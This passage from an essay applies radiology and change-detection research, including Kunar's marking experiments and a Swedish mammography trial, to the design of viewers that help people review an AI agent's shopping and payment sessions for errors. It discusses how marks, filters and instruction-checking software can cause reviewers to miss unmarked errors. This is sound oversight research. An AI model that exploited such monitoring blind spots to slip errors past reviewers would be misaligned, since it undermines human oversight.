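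The same could happen with the toner order. A manager might stop the payment because of a harmless change that the viewer had marked. That would prevent the monthly payments for now, but she still wouldn't know about the tick.

People may also search an image less thoroughly at first when they know that marks will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image when they expected to see marks afterwards. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, notes that few researchers have measured how marks affect radiologists' searches. It is therefore hard to tell whether people miss unmarked cancers because they never look at them or because they look and decide that nothing is wrong.

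Kunar also tested optional marks. After giving a first verdict, people could ask to see any marks, but did for only 34% of the images. They were not significantly more likely to ask when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when marks appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Reviewers might similarly ignore a "show differences" button, because they don't know which sessions contain an error they have missed.

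### Hints in words

A viewer could also show the reviewer a hint in words, such as the caption "cart updated". Perry (2019), in *The Effect of Task Interruptions and Reliable Cues on Detecting Changes Within Dynamic Scenes*, tested such hints with 81 students. They watched 24 short videos of everyday scenes, and in eight of them an object changed colour or brightness, appeared or disappeared. The students knew such changes might happen and had to report any they saw.

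One group saw titles related to the object that changed, such as "Cars parked on the road" when a car changed. Another group saw unrelated titles, and a third saw only a number. In half the videos, a question covered the screen for six seconds, and any change happened during that time. The table gives the average number of changes, out of four, that students found.

| Video title | No interruption | Interruption |
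|---|---|---|
| Related to the change | 1.69 | 0.57 |
| A number | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| Unrelated to the change | 0.88 | 0.59 |

Without an interruption, students found more changes with related titles than with unrelated ones, but the advantage of related titles over plain numbers could be due to chance. When a question covered the change, students found only about one in seven, whatever the title.

This seems to conflict with the flicker task, in which a cue word helped people a great deal. But Perry's students saw each change only once, and a title like "Cars parked on the road" didn't identify which car to remember. A caption like "cart updated" would be just as vague.

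### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence in favour of marks comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI. The AI-supported group raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in that group, though the difference could be due to chance.

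This is far better evidence about working radiologists than Kunar's experiments, whose participants had no previous training in reading mammograms. It also differs from the experience with older marking software. Kunar notes that studies had found that such software did little to improve cancer detection, although the United States was spending an estimated $400 million a year on it.

The AI in the Swedish trial marked suspicious areas, but it also scored each scan for risk and sorted the scans, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists could give the high-risk scans more attention. Cancers were also more common among those scans, which should have made radiologists less likely to miss one. The trial tested the whole system, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the marks.

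An equivalent system for agents would sort sessions as well as draw boxes on screenshots. It might assign two reviewers to payments to new payees and one to routine orders. A trial of that system also wouldn't show whether the boxes help, unless some reviewers got the sorting without them.

The trial is consistent with the experiments on unmarked cancers, because a good marking system can raise the total number of cancers people find even if it makes them worse at finding the ones it doesn't mark.

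### Two hundred marks for two errors

Radiology software marks only areas that may show disease, whereas a tool that compares screenshots marks every difference. If each of the 40 frames in the toner session had five marks, for changes such as new text, updated totals and the clock, there would be 200 marks. Two of them would show errors: the quantity in frame 15 and the payee in frame 27.

A viewer could instead mark only recipients, amounts and quantities. Suppose this leaves 12 marks, including the two that matter, and that the reviewer spends three seconds on each:

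| | Every difference | Recipients, amounts and quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the session | 200 | 12 |
| Marks that show an error | 2 | 2 |
| Marks to check per error | 100 | 6 |
| Time at three seconds each | 10 minutes | 36 seconds |

The numbers are invented, but any filter that removes most of the harmless marks and keeps both errors will have a similar effect. It saves time and raises the share of marks that show an error, here from 1% to about 17%. In the baggage experiment, observers missed 30% of targets when targets appeared only 1% of the time.

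The filter also removes marks from other kinds of errors. If the agent had picked an old delivery address, paid from the wrong account or set the wrong payment date, the full set of marks would have included the mistake, but the filtered set would not. The mammogram experiments suggest that people might then be less likely to find the mistake than if the viewer had marked nothing.

Designers can add addresses, accounts and dates to the filter, which adds more marks, but they can only add the kinds of field they think of. DiffIE's users most valued highlights on important changes they hadn't expected, and a fixed list of fields is likely to miss some of those changes. Teevan and colleagues considered showing only the changes likely to interest the user, but thought that something might be lost even if the software chose well.

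### Marking departures from the instruction

Software could instead mark only the parts of the page that seem to conflict with the manager's request. For instance, it could put "asked for 12" beside the 21 in the cart, so the reviewer sees both numbers and the reason for the mark.

| Error | Every difference | Recipients, amounts and quantities | Departures from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
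| (a) 21 cartridges | Marked, among 200 | Marked, among 12 | Marked |
| (b) Wrong payee | Marked, among 200 | Marked, among 12 | Marked if the full name is visible |
| (c) Monthly payment | Highlighted only as part of a new form | Not marked | Marked only if the software infers that the manager wants to pay once |

Only this method, of the three, could single out the tick. It could also keep marking the 21 in every later frame, while a difference mark appears only in frame 15, when the number changes.

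The drawback is that the software has to interpret the request, which is unnecessary for detecting a difference between two frames. If the manager had written "the usual order", the software would need a record of what she usually buys. It could also make the same mistake as the agent, particularly if both use the same model, and a page without marks would then look as if it had passed a check.

Some rates from the experiments give a rough idea of how many errors the software would have to catch. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain 100 errors. In the baggage experiment, people missed 16% of targets when one display in ten contained one. In Kunar's experiment, they missed 6% of correctly marked cancers and at least 40% of the others when the marks appeared at once. At those rates:

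no marks: 100 × 16% = 16 errors missed

software marks 90 of the errors: 90 × 6% + 10 × 40% ≈ 9 missed

software marks 50 of the errors: 50 × 6% + 50 × 40% = 23 missed

These rates come from different tasks, and the rates for screenshots could be quite different. But if marks make people worse at finding unmarked errors, software that marks too few errors can do more harm than good. At these rates, it would have to mark about 71% of errors for the help to offset the harm. Marking every difference, or only recipients, amounts and quantities, would mark two of the three toner errors, or 67%.
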